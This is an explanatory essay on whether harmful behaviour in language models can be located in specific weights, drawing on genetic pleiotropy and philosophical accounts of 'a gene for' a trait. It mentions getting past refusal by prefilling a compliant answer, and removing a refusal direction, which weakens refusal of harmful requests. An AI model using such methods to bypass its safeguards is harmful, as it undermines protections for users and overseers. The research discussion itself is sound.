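# Pleiotropy and the claim that harmful behavior is located in specific weights

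## What it means to locate a behavior in a model's weights

Pleiotropy is the influence of one gene on several traits. For example, mutations in the human gene for one liver enzyme cause phenylketonuria, a disease that, if untreated, impairs intellectual development and lightens the skin and hair. Polygenicity is the converse, in which many genes influence one trait. Human height is polygenic and depends on thousands of genetic variants.

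Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show both patterns. They compute text using billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Most weights contribute to many kinds of output, and each kind of output depends on a great many weights. Researchers still try to find the weights responsible for particular behaviors, including harmful ones. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that deleting a very small share of a model's weights sharply cut its ability to answer harmful requests. A claim that a specific set of weights, neurons or directions is responsible for a behavior is called a localization claim. Such claims raise a problem that philosophers of biology have long debated about the phrase "a gene for" a trait, which is what could make a component that serves many functions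 a component "for" one of them.

### Weights, neurons and layers

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a program picks one, and the cycle repeats with the new token added. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, describes how the model gets from tokens to probabilities. Each token becomes a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" ends up different after "river" than after "money". The feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector rather than replacing it, so a late layer works on the running sum of everything the earlier layers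 contributed.

The feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of the weights, and they contain the units that researchers usually mean by "neuron". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the exact form. If x is the vector that arrives, the network's output is

FFN(x) = Σ g(x · in) out

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer, and each neuron has its own list of incoming weights ("in") and of outgoing weights ("out"). The product x · in measures how closely the arriving vector matches the neuron's incoming weights. The function g turns that match into the neuron's activity, and the layer adds the outgoing weights to the running sum in proportion to the activity. Meta's report on its openly released Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a sense of the scale. In the version with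 8 billion weights, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons. That makes 458,752 neurons with at least 8,192 weights apiece. One weight is a single entry in a long pattern, and its effect on the text depends on the rest of the pattern and on every later layer.

Neurons are easier to describe than weights, but many also lack a single function. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active on images of cats and on images of cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more properties than it has dimensions, so the properties overlap. Many researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that represent a property such as toxicity.

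In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish between starting with a model's components and working out their roles, and starting with a role and looking for components that fit it. Researchers studying harmful behavior mostly use the second approach. They start with a role, such as "writes harmful answers", and rank components by how well they fit it. Some component always ranks first, whether or not it is the only one with that role.

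### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text, compares the predicted probabilities at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to pretrain Llama 3. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given an instruction, it may add similar text instead of following the instruction. It also reproduces the toxicity and misinformation in its training data.

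Developers then train the model further to make it an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-token training on examples of requests paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict those choices, then trains the language model to score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model, to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Safety training uses the same methods, with examples and pairs that include harmful requests for which the desired response is a refusal.

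Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the whole training sequence for one family of models in *Olmo 3*: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, two much shorter stages on selected text, then supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the model with 32 billion weights, training the base model took about 47 days and everything after it took about nine. Safety training therefore changes a network that already has most of its abilities. The training objective scores only the output, and the algorithm adjusts the weights together to improve that score, so no one assigns a function to any individual weight at any stage.

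### Three ways of intervening

The crudest intervention is deletion, also called pruning. Researchers set chosen weights to zero and test what the model can still do, much as neurologists have inferred a brain region's role from what patients lose when it is damaged. Some experimenters instead zero a component's activity during a single run and leave its weights unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for caution with these experiments, and both also apply to deleting weights. Zeroing can push the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use, in which case a breakdown is weak evidence of the component's usual role. Later components can also compensate for the loss, which hides what the missing part contributed.

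Steering changes the model's activity while it runs. Researchers typically record activity on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction r. They can then add a multiple of r to the running vector x, or scale r to length one and remove the part of x that lies along it by computing x − (x · r)r. Engineers can also build the removal permanently into the weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding one such direction induced refusals on a set of 100 harmless instructions. Removing a direction may also affect behavior that users want to keep. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied over-refusal, in which a model declines safe requests that resemble harmful ones. Removing the general refusal direction corrected over-refusal only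 incidentally and also disrupted refusal of harmful requests.

Retraining, or fine-tuning, continues the training process on new examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to the layers. The training algorithm determines where the changes go, so retraining alone doesn't show where a behavior is located. Researchers can learn more by comparing the network before and after retraining, or by deleting something from it first and seeing whether retraining brings the behavior back.

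### What studies of "harmful behavior" measure

Toxicity is rude, hateful or abusive wording, and researchers score it with a classifier, a separate model that rates text. Harmful-response generation means writing a usable answer to a harmful request. Polite instructions for writing malware can be harmful without containing any toxic words, while insults are toxic but don't help anyone commit a crime. Orgad and colleagues score generation with a classifier called StrongREJECT, which rates responses from 0 to 1 based on whether they contain specific, relevant information, so a vague answer scores low even if the model has not refused.

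Refusal is usually measured crudely, by searching the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* paired this measure with a separate safety score, since a response without such phrases may still contain nothing harmful. The difference between refusing and being unable to comply matters for localization, because an edit that makes a model refuse everything will lower its harmful-response score but may leave its ability to write such responses untouched. Measuring that ability requires getting past refusal first, for instance by supplying the opening words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue.

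Recognizing harm means being able to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, or to explain the danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal, which suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are not a single mechanism. To separate the two directions, they appended a question to harmless instructions asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

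In the comments on a LessWrong post about the work, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may have a fairly shallow effect, bringing out words of refusal. The flipped answers are still good evidence that the harmfulness direction differs from refusal. There is weaker evidence in the unchanged answers that the model's assessment stayed the same, because "No" is the right answer about a harmless request and also a word that refusal steering would likely promote.

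*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a later study, supports the separation with a different method. It compared the refusal direction with the wider set of directions involved in moral judgment and found that only a tenth of the refusal direction's length lay within that set. Refusal depended on a signal of harm, but hardly at all on the broader moral content the model used to judge scenarios right or wrong.

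So a claim to have found the weights for "harm" is incomplete until it names the behavior that the researchers measured.

### Four readings of a localization claim

Someone who holds certain weights responsible for harmful answers could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. *Association*: the weights, or the activity they produce, go along with the behavior.
2. *Difference-making*: altering the weights, in stated conditions, changes the behavior.
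3. *Separability*: altering them changes the behavior and little else.
4. *Sufficiency*: the weights are enough to produce the behavior.

Evidence for one reading of "located" is not enough to support a stronger one, so the results of any experiment, in genetics or on language models, have to be checked against each reading separately.

Association is easy to establish. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's internal activity. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations and may miss the variables that cause the output. For example, a probe that picks out requests for explosives might be detecting the topic of chemistry.

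Difference-making requires an intervention, but it is still a modest standard. Deleting a model's entire first layer would stop harmful answers, but it would stop all other answers too. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that even a precise edit can mislead about where factual knowledge is located. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. To locate a fact, they garbled its subject with random noise, copied in the internal state of a few adjacent layers from an undisturbed run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this restored. Then they rewrote the fact by editing a single layer, and repeated the edit at other layers.

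The edits had an average success score above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. Where the tracing had located the fact made practically no difference. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8 percent. An edit that works in one place therefore does not show that the behavior was located there, or that the same edit would have failed elsewhere.

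Safety engineers usually want separability, which comes in degrees. Researchers measure it by strengthening an intervention step by step and plotting the reduction in unwanted behavior against the loss of the model's other abilities. The result also depends on what they test. An edit can show no damage on tests of mathematics and general knowledge and still make the model refuse harmless requests of a kind that the tests didn't include.

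No small set of weights can be literally sufficient for harmful behavior, because writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, vocabulary and knowledge of the subject. Orgad and colleagues claim "necessity but not sufficiency" for the weights they identified, and note that the model collapses when all the others are zeroed. In a weaker sense, a component is sufficient if switching it on produces the behavior when the rest of the network is in place. The refusal direction comes close to meeting this standard, since adding it caused refusals of harmless instructions, but the rest of the network is still needed to turn the added activity into a sentence of refusal.

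## Conceptual arguments: when is a gene "for" a trait?

Geneticists once hoped to change organisms one trait at a time. William Bateson, who named the field, wrote in 1902 that "we can pull out the yellowness and plug in greenness". The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler (2006), in *A Gene for*, traces this idea to preformationism, an old theory that the egg or sperm holds all the adult's traits ready-made and development only enlarges them. Each inherited particle would then correspond to one trait. Breeding experiments soon ruled that out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, they showed that traits are polygenic and that most genes are pleiotropic. The only causal claim geneticists could justify was that a difference in a gene leads to one or more differences in the organism.

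They went on talking about genes "for" eye color and for diseases anyway, and biologists and philosophers still disagree about what the phrase means. Four cases illustrate the disagreement. *Genes 'for' Phenotypes* (Kaplan and Pigliucci, 2001) discusses the first, second and fourth, which are real.

- *Sickle-cell hemoglobin.* A mutation known as HbS changes one letter of the DNA for hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The protein then has the amino acid valine where it would normally have glutamic acid. Two copies of the mutation cause sickle-cell disease, which is often fatal without treatment. One copy causes at most mild anemia and gives some protection against malaria.
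- *FY-0.* People with this gene variant lack a blood substance called FY, and its absence makes it hard for one malaria parasite, *Plasmodium vivax*, to multiply. About 87 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have the variant. It is almost absent from populations with no history of malaria.
- *The dyslexia gene.* The biologist Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that causes a particular brain lesion, which leaves people unable to learn to read.
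- *hsp90.* This fruit-fly gene codes for a protein that helps flies withstand heat. When mutations or chemicals impair the protein, almost any part of the adult body may develop abnormally, and the rest of the fly's genes determine which abnormalities appear.

### Genes as difference-makers

*In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) gives the most permissive account. Dawkins writes that a geneticist who speaks of a "gene for brown eyes" is describing a difference between individuals. People with one allele, or version of the gene, have brown eyes, and people with a different allele at the same place on the chromosome do not, provided they all develop in a normal environment with the usual set of other genes. If everyone had two copies of the brown-eye allele and no other color ever occurred, the phrase would be meaningless. He adds that the geneticist never means that the gene affects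 nothing else, or that no other gene contributes to the color, since building an eye takes a vast number of genes.

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher tightened this definition in 1988. They said that a position on a chromosome affects a trait if swapping the alleles there would change the trait in "standard environments". Kaplan and Pigliucci reply that it isn't obvious which environments are standard, or why those should count for more than others. In *The strategic gene*, Haig needs no such standard because he defines the environment as everything the alternatives under comparison share, including other genes. The difference can also be statistical. According to The Bactra Review's *The Causes of Evolution*, a gene is a gene for height if different versions of it lead to different distributions of height, all else being equal.

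Dawkins uses a hypothetical dyslexia gene to show how broadly the definition applies. If one allele reliably caused a brain lesion that left people unable to read, its ordinary alternative, which nearly everyone has, would make the difference between reading and not reading. By the definition, that alternative would be a gene for reading, absurd as that sounds for a complicated, learned skill. The skill's complexity is irrelevant, because a simple cause can make the difference between two complex outcomes. Dawkins compares genes to the words of a recipe. Changing one word may account for every consistent difference between two batches of cakes, even though no crumb of a cake corresponds to that word.

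He accepts that such a gene would have other effects too, and that choosing which one to name it after is "simply a matter of convenience". In the Stone Age, the same allele might have been called a gene for being unable to read animal footprints. A gene for total blindness also prevents reading, but nobody would name it for that. So people name a gene after the effect that interests them, which may not be its largest or its only important one.

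Sterelny and Kitcher warned that it is "perennially tempting" to move from talk of genes for a trait to the claim that natural selection can shape that trait independently of the organism's others. HbS is a counterexample. The mutation makes a difference to malaria resistance, because one copy gives protection, and selection has kept it common where malaria is common. But as more people carry one copy, more children inherit two and get sickle-cell disease. Selection could not increase resistance through this mutation without also increasing the disease.

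### Genes as products of selection

Kaplan and Pigliucci think that making a difference is too weak a condition for the word "for". An ocean current may erode a beach, and scientists may understand exactly how it does so, but the current is not for eroding the beach. They would reserve "gene for" for cases in which a gene's association with a trait explains why natural selection has recently maintained the gene in a population. A trait of this kind is the gene's selected function. Ideally, they write, a researcher would know four things:

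1. that the gene and the trait are statistically associated;
2. the most important biochemical and developmental steps from the gene to the trait;
3. that natural selection probably acted on the trait in the species' recent history;
4. that this selection can account for the persistence of the gene.

Kaplan and Pigliucci expect that researchers will rarely, if ever, meet all four demands. Many of the experiments that would reveal the developmental steps, such as disabling or substituting genes, would be unethical in humans. They therefore only tentatively call FY-0 a gene for partial malaria resistance, even though they find it a natural example. They reject the dyslexia gene outright, because causing dyslexia would not have led selection to keep a gene. They also reject a gene for reading, since reading ability was probably never under direct selection.

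When a gene has several effects, they separate the one that explains its survival from the others. They suggest that HbS is a version of a gene for gas exchange that has partly evolved into a gene for malaria resistance. It causes anemia but is not for anemia, because it has survived in spite of that effect. They allow that hsp90 is for protecting the fly's development from heat. The protein also masks genetic variation that would otherwise alter the fly's body, which lets the variation build up over generations. This may matter a great deal for evolution, but they don't count it as something the gene is for.

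The effects of damage can be a poor guide to function. Kaplan and Pigliucci discuss the example of *phyB*, a light-sensing plant gene. Plants with mutations in *phyB* differ from normal plants in their leaf production, but Kaplan and Pigliucci think this is probably because the mutants grow more slowly overall, not because the gene has much to do with leaves. An experimenter who only counted leaves would find a real effect and could easily mistake it for the gene's role.

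A gene can also lose its function. One hypothesis holds that the alleles behind cystic fibrosis became common because a single copy protected people against typhoid, which has long since stopped being a major threat in Western populations. Kaplan and Pigliucci argue that if this is right, the alleles were once "for" typhoid resistance but now persist through inertia and are no longer "for" anything.

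This account rules out much of what geneticists ordinarily say. Doctors speak of the gene for Huntington's disease, and none of them supposes that selection favored the disease. The philosopher Nicholas Agar also connects "gene for" with selection, but he would still let researchers apply the phrase to harmful and neutral effects. Kaplan and Pigliucci would not, in part because newspaper reports of a gene "for" intelligence or promiscuity mislead the public about what geneticists have found. The weaker sense is still coherent, though the risk of misleading people is a good reason for care in talking to journalists. A geneticist can avoid the confusion by stating the comparison. A gene's selected function explains why it is there, but someone who plans to alter the gene also needs to know what will change, and the gene's history may not show that.

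### Which accounts pleiotropy threatens

Kendler sets the highest standard for claiming that X is a gene for Y. He considers how strong and specific the association is, whether the effect holds in all known environments, how directly the gene leads to the trait, and whether genes are the right level at which to explain the trait. In a perfectly specific relationship, X would influence no other disorder and no other gene would influence Y, so pleiotropy and polygenicity both count against the claim.

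Kendler applied these criteria to psychiatric disorders, and the genetic evidence met none of them. He measured strength with the odds ratio, the odds of illness among people with a gene variant divided by the odds among people without it. Ten pooled estimates for individual genes and psychiatric disorders ranged from 1.07 to 1.57, compared with about 20 for heavy smoking and one type of lung cancer.

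The three accounts give different verdicts on the four cases:

| Gene and trait | Difference-making (Dawkins; Sterelny and Kitcher) | Recent selection (Kaplan and Pigliucci) | Strong and specific link (Kendler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbS and malaria resistance | Yes | Yes, where malaria still maintains it | No, because it also causes anemia |
| HbS and anemia | Yes | No | Not strictly, because it also affects malaria resistance |
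| FY-0 and malaria resistance | Yes | Tentatively | Doubtful, because the protection is partial |
| Dyslexia gene and dyslexia | Yes | No | No, because it would almost certainly have other effects |
| *hsp90* and abnormal body parts | Yes, for a given genetic background | No, it is for protection from heat | No, because the effects are many and vary with other genes |

Only Kendler's standard counts a gene's other effects against calling it a gene "for" a trait. Dawkins builds pleiotropy into his definition, and Kaplan and Pigliucci say a gene can be "for" one of its effects and merely associated with the rest. They see pleiotropy mainly as a problem of evidence, because when a gene has several effects, it is harder to establish which one kept the gene in the population.

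Kendler's standard is best understood as a test of whether a gene is a good target for the kind of breeding Bateson hoped for, in which breeders exchange one trait and leave everything else alone. A gene that fails may still have a large and reliable effect on the trait, so failing the test doesn't rule it out as a cause.

### Whether genes deserve special treatment

Another dispute is over whether genes deserve a special place among the many causes of a trait. Developmental systems theorists such as Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray argue that organisms develop through interactions among genes, cells and surroundings, and that biologists have wrongly put genes at the center. Gray wrote that he wanted to "dislodge the gene from the privileged site" it had occupied. For example, HbS protects people only where there are malaria parasites, and the dyslexia gene would make no difference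 to literacy in a society without writing. Kaplan and Pigliucci reply that one can accept all of this and still hold that some genes are for some traits. The theory is a reason to be careful about what we infer from the phrase "gene for."

The philosopher Lenny Moss argues that much of the confusion comes from conflating two concepts. A Gene-P is a predictor of a trait. In this sense, people who have a gene for cystic fibrosis can expect the disease. A Gene-D is a stretch of DNA that cells use as a template for making RNA and proteins, which play roles in many traits. The dyslexia gene is purely a Gene-P, since Dawkins described it entirely by its outcome. *hsp90* is clearly a Gene-D, and it predicts little about a fly's body unless one knows the fly's other genes. The mistake is to assume that a sequence that predicts a trait must contain a plan for it.

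In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) defends geneticists' focus on genes. He accepts that other parts of the cell are just as necessary, even for the order of amino acids in a protein. But necessary causes can still differ in how they relate to their effects, including in their causal specificity. *Causal selection in context* (2025) defines a maximally specific cause as one that can take several states, each of which produces one distinct state of the effect, or close to one. In the standard example, from the philosopher Marcel Weber, a biologist could produce any protein chain of a given length by changing the DNA sequence. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, affects whether the cell makes a protein and how fast, but altering it doesn't change the protein's sequence.

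Kendler uses "specificity" to mean whether a gene has only one effect, while Waters uses it to mean how finely a cause controls a given effect. A gene can control the sequence of one protein very finely and still influence many traits, because the protein has many uses.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, use information theory to turn the idea into a number. The measure is the mutual information between the settings that an experimenter gives the cause and the effects that follow:

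I = Σ p(c) p(e | c) log₂ [p(e | c) / p(e)]

Here p(c) is the probability of setting the cause to state c, p(e | c) is the probability of effect e given that setting, and p(e) is the overall probability of e. The sum runs over all combinations of settings and effects. A switch with two equally likely positions, each with its own effect, scores 1 bit. A dial with eight equally likely positions, each with its own effect, scores 3 bits. If the same dial is in one position 99 percent of the time and the other seven are equally likely, it scores only about 0.1 bits. As Griffiths and colleagues point out, a cause's specificity is therefore not well defined until someone states how probable its states are.

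DNA does well on this measure as a cause of protein sequences, though it isn't unique. In humans and many other organisms, splicing factors also influence the sequence in a specific way, because they help determine which pieces of the RNA copy the cell joins together. The case for DNA is weaker still for whole traits. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, discusses proteins that trigger the growth of an entire body part. Biologists call such a trigger permissive because it starts a process whose details depend on something else, whereas an instructive cause determines the details. Impairing *hsp90* is permissive in this sense, because other genes determine the shape of the abnormalities. The dyslexia gene would also be permissive, since it would affect whether people could learn to read, while their schooling determined what they could read.

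### Comparing weights with an alternative

Philosophers and biologists developed these accounts for genes. Extending them to a language model's weights is a new argument that none of the works above makes.

Difference-making is the easiest to extend. Suppose that someone says that a set of weights W is for harmful answers. The claim needs alternative values W′ for those weights, a set of test prompts D, and a score s for the behavior. If M is the original model and M′ is the same model with W′ in place of W, the difference that the weights make is

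Δ = average over D of [s(M′) − s(M)]

A model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so the average should also cover repeated answers to each prompt. The weights are "for" the behavior, in Dawkins's sense, if Δ clearly differs from zero. But the result may depend on the choice of W′, D and s.

Deletion experiments usually set weights to zero, which is more like disabling a gene than replacing it with an ordinary allele. Researchers could instead substitute the values the weights had before safety training, or their average value across the layer. These comparisons may give different results, just as one allele may differ from a second in its effect on a trait but not from a third. The phrase "weights for harmful answers" therefore has no definite meaning until researchers specify what they are comparing the weights with.

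The prompts correspond to the standard environment. Just as HbS gives no visible protection where there is no malaria, a set of weights may make no visible difference to harmful answers if the model refuses every request in the test. If we follow Haig, the other weights are also part of the environment, so a finding about one model may not hold for another model, or for the same model after further training.

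Changing the score s while keeping everything else fixed reveals the weights' other effects. If deleting the weights lowers scores for both harmful answers and chemistry, then on this account they are for both. A researcher who calls them "harm weights" has chosen the label for convenience, as Dawkins did with his dyslexia gene. The label is fine if readers know what it means. But safety engineers want separability, so they have a strong motive to make the inference that Sterelny and Kitcher warned against. To establish separability, they have to measure Δ for each of the other abilities they care about.

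The *phyB* case suggests that researchers who edit a model's weights should always compare the edited model's answers to harmful requests with its answers to harmless requests of similar difficulty. An edit that makes the model worse at writing anything will also lower its harmful-response scores, much as the mutant plant's leaf production changed because it grew slowly. The comparison would help distinguish a general decline from one specific to harmful responses.

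Moss's distinction also applies to neurons. A neuron is comparable to a Gene-P when we identify it by the toxic output its activity predicts, and to a Gene-D when we identify it by its incoming and outgoing weights, which the network uses on every kind of text. Calling it a "toxicity neuron" is accurate if we mean that its activity predicts toxic output, but may badly mislead readers about what the neuron does.

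Deletion experiments can show only limited causal specificity. They compare intact weights with zeroed ones, so the cause has only two states and its mutual information with any effect can't exceed 1 bit, however large the effect. Such an experiment can show that the weights affect whether the model gives a harmful answer, but not that they determine what the answer contains. The user's request controls the content much more finely, since replacing the name of one poison with another changes the answer throughout. Turning refusal on or off is closer to changing RNA polymerase, because it affects whether an answer appears, while the request and the model's knowledge supply the content.

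### Weights and their training history

Selected function is harder to extend, because the procedure that trains language models differs from natural selection. Natural selection requires a population. Different alleles already exist in it, and some become more common because their carriers leave more descendants. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, works on a single network with no rivals. It adjusts each weight w to reduce the loss, a penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability:

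new w = w − η × average of (∂L/∂w)

L is the loss on one training example, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which that loss changes as w changes. The average is over a batch of examples, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection acts on them afterwards, whereas a gradient step is calculated from the loss. A weight also changes by small amounts throughout training instead of surviving intact or disappearing, as an allele can. So Kaplan and Pigliucci's definition does not apply literally, since a single network contains no population in which a weight could become common. A looser version does apply, in which a weight has its present value because of what that value contributed to the training objective.

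On the looser version, producing toxic text is much more plausibly a selected function than dyslexia is. Natural selection had no basis for favoring an inability to read, but pretraining rewards the prediction of insults and slurs wherever the training text contains them. So some weights may have their present values partly because those values help predict toxic text.

The update rule offers a way to check. Suppose that toxic text makes up a share p of the training data and that a weight has settled, so that the pushes on it cancel out on average:

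p × g(toxic) + (1 − p) × g(other) = 0

Here g(toxic) and g(other) are the average values of ∂L/∂w on the two kinds of text. If g(toxic) is not zero, toxic text is helping to hold the weight in place, and the weight would start to move if developers continued training without that text. This is the closest equivalent in a network to the recent maintenance of a gene. The equation simplifies real training, where weights may never fully settle and developers use more complex update rules.

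A push from toxic text is still not enough to show that a weight is for toxicity, because the weight may respond to the ordinary grammar and common words in hateful comments. Researchers would need to compare that push with the one from polite comments on the same subjects. Toxic text would probably also push on a great many weights to some degree, since each training example can affect most of the network. Selected function would then be a matter of degree, spread across the network, unless the toxic push were concentrated in a few places.

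The claim is weaker for harmful-response generation. Pretraining directly rewards predicting an insult in a hostile thread. Writing a usable answer to a request for malware, however, may draw on programming knowledge gained from ordinary code and a habit of following instructions gained from harmless examples. In that case, harmful answers, like anemia in people with HbS, would be a by-product of something favored for other reasons. Refusal has the clearest selected function, because developers choose examples and preference pairs specifically to produce it.

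Safety training lowers the probability of toxic answers, so it may no longer reinforce the weights that pretraining shaped to predict toxic text. Some of these weights might persist through inertia, like the cystic fibrosis alleles. Others might persist because they also help the model recognize abuse, which it needs to do to refuse or to explain the harm. A developer who deleted weights of the second kind because of their pretraining history could also damage the model's ability to recognize abuse.

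Kaplan and Pigliucci's four demands are in some ways easier to meet for models than for people. Developers can record which text a model saw and save copies of its weights at many points in training. They can also disable any component, or train a small model twice, once with toxic text and once without, to see which features of the network depend on that text. Even with a complete history of this kind, they would still have to measure the weights' other present effects.

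## Evidence from genetics: how many traits one gene affects

For most of the twentieth century, geneticists had little data on how many traits a typical gene affects, and theorists often assumed that every gene affects every trait. Over the past two decades, researchers have deleted thousands of genes in yeast and mice and compared the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people. They found that most genes detectably affect only a small share of the traits examined. The size of that share depends on how sensitive the measurements are and on what counts as a trait.

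### How one gene comes to affect several traits

A gene can affect two traits separately because the body uses its product in two places. Geneticists call this horizontal pleiotropy. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives the example of *CryAB*, a human gene that is active in the eye and the heart. Researchers have linked both cataracts and heart muscle disease to mutations that shorten the gene's protein, and neither condition leads to the other.

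Often a gene's product does only one chemical job, which several processes need. The yeast gene *HIS7* codes for an enzyme whose single reaction helps make both histidine, an amino acid, and purines, which are components of DNA. This seems to be the usual arrangement in yeast, where genes that affected growth in more environments took part in more biological processes but had about as many molecular functions as other genes. It is hard to block one use of such an enzyme without blocking the other, because both depend on the same reaction.

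In vertical pleiotropy, a mutation changes one trait, and that change alters another. Sickle-cell hemoglobin deforms red blood cells, for instance, and the deformed cells then block small vessels. To detect this kind, researchers compare people with and without the mutation who are alike in the intermediate trait. Suppose that a mutation raises the risk of high blood pressure and also shortens life. If the difference in life span disappears among people with similar blood pressure, the mutation shortened life by raising blood pressure. If the difference stays the same, the two effects are separate. In the simplest case,

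total effect on B = direct effect on B + (effect on A × effect of A on B)

where A is blood pressure and B is life span. The comparison can mislead if something else, such as smoking, influences both traits.

The distinction matters for treatment. In phenylketonuria, a buildup of the amino acid phenylalanine causes both the brain damage and the lighter coloring, so a diet low in phenylalanine can prevent both. Treating one effect of a *CryAB* mutation would not help with the other.

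Some pleiotropy is only apparent. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test hundreds of thousands or millions of positions in the DNA to see whether people with different letters there also differ in a trait. People inherit neighboring stretches of DNA together, so a result usually identifies a region rather than a single variant. Two traits may be associated with the same region because one variant affects both, or because neighboring variants each affect a different trait. Zhang calls the shared result statistical pleiotropy until someone shows that a single variant is responsible. Deleting a known gene avoids this ambiguity, because the experimenter chose the only difference between the altered organism and the unaltered one.

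### What the surveys found

In the largest yeast surveys, researchers worked with collections of strains that each lacked one gene. They measured the shape of the cells or grew the strains under different conditions, then compared each strain with normal yeast. Zhang collects the results of these experiments and of similar work on other species:

| Organism and method | Traits examined | Median number affected | Share of traits |
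|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, genes deleted | 279 features of cell shape | 7 | about 2% |
| Yeast, genes deleted | growth in 22 environments | 2 | 9% |
| Nematode worms, genes suppressed | 44 features of the early embryo | 4 | 9% |
| Mice, genes deleted | 308 features of anatomy and physiology | 6 | 2% |
| Mice, natural variation in DNA regions | 70 features of the skeleton | 6 | 8.6% |
| Humans, genome-wide association by gene | 558 diseases and other traits | 5 | 0.9% |

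In every survey, most genes or regions affected only a few traits, while a small number affected many. The two most pleiotropic human genes, *TNXB* and *ATF6B*, were each associated with 123 of the 558 traits. The human median excludes genes with no associations, so it is higher than the figure for a typical gene.

The same human data can also make pleiotropy look nearly universal. Regions associated with at least one trait covered more than half of the genome, and 90 percent of them overlapped with regions for several traits. The two results are compatible, because a region can contain many genes and studying 558 traits creates many opportunities for overlap. Published estimates also vary widely. According to *Pleiotropic expression quantitative trait loci are enriched in enhancers* (2024), earlier studies estimated that the human genome contains between 18,000 and 75,000 pleiotropic variants,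 and that pleiotropic regions have a combined length of between 180 million and 1.7 billion DNA letters.

Deletion surveys in yeast leave out essential genes, because the cells die without them. Bauer, Li and Siegal (2015), in *Essential gene disruptions reveal complex relationships between phenotypic robustness, pleiotropy, and fitness*, instead reduced the activity of most of these genes and photographed the cells. They found that the cells' ability to keep a consistent shape depended more on essential genes than on dispensable ones. Surveys limited to dispensable genes therefore probably underestimate pleiotropy.

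A gene's side effects also depend on the rest of the genome. *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts* (2024) compared the effects of deleting the same 100 genes in two strains of one yeast species. The genes code for transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. About 85 percent of the effects on other genes' activity differed between the strains. The effects that both strains shared tended to involve the deleted gene's known function, while the rest looked more like incidental responses. Measurements of 184 features of cell shape were consistent with these results.

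### When a gene's effects conflict

Antagonistic pleiotropy occurs when a gene or mutation improves one trait and worsens another. The biologist George Williams proposed in 1957 that it explains aging. Natural selection may favor a mutation that helps an animal reproduce early in life even if the mutation causes harm later, when fewer animals are still alive and breeding. In human data that Zhang cites, genetic variants associated with more reproduction tend to be associated with shorter lives, which fits the proposal.

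A mutation's effects can also conflict between environments. In one experiment, researchers grew yeast in five media in turn, for 224 generations each. Mutations that spread quickly in one medium often became rare again in the next. Researchers testing only the medium where these mutations spread would have classed them as improvements.

Deleting a gene that affects more than one trait may be the wrong remedy. Removing the yeast gene *PDR17* from a laboratory strain slows growth in one medium and speeds it up in another. Wild strains that face similar conditions have kept the gene but reduced its activity where it does harm. The study that reported this found signs of the same adjustment in over 80 percent of the genes it tested.

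### Does every gene affect every trait?

The idea of universal pleiotropy goes back to a model the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation as a random step in that space. A random step almost always moves the point at least slightly along every dimension, so the mutation changes every trait. Modular pleiotropy is the rival view that genes fall into groups, each of which mainly affects its own set of related traits.

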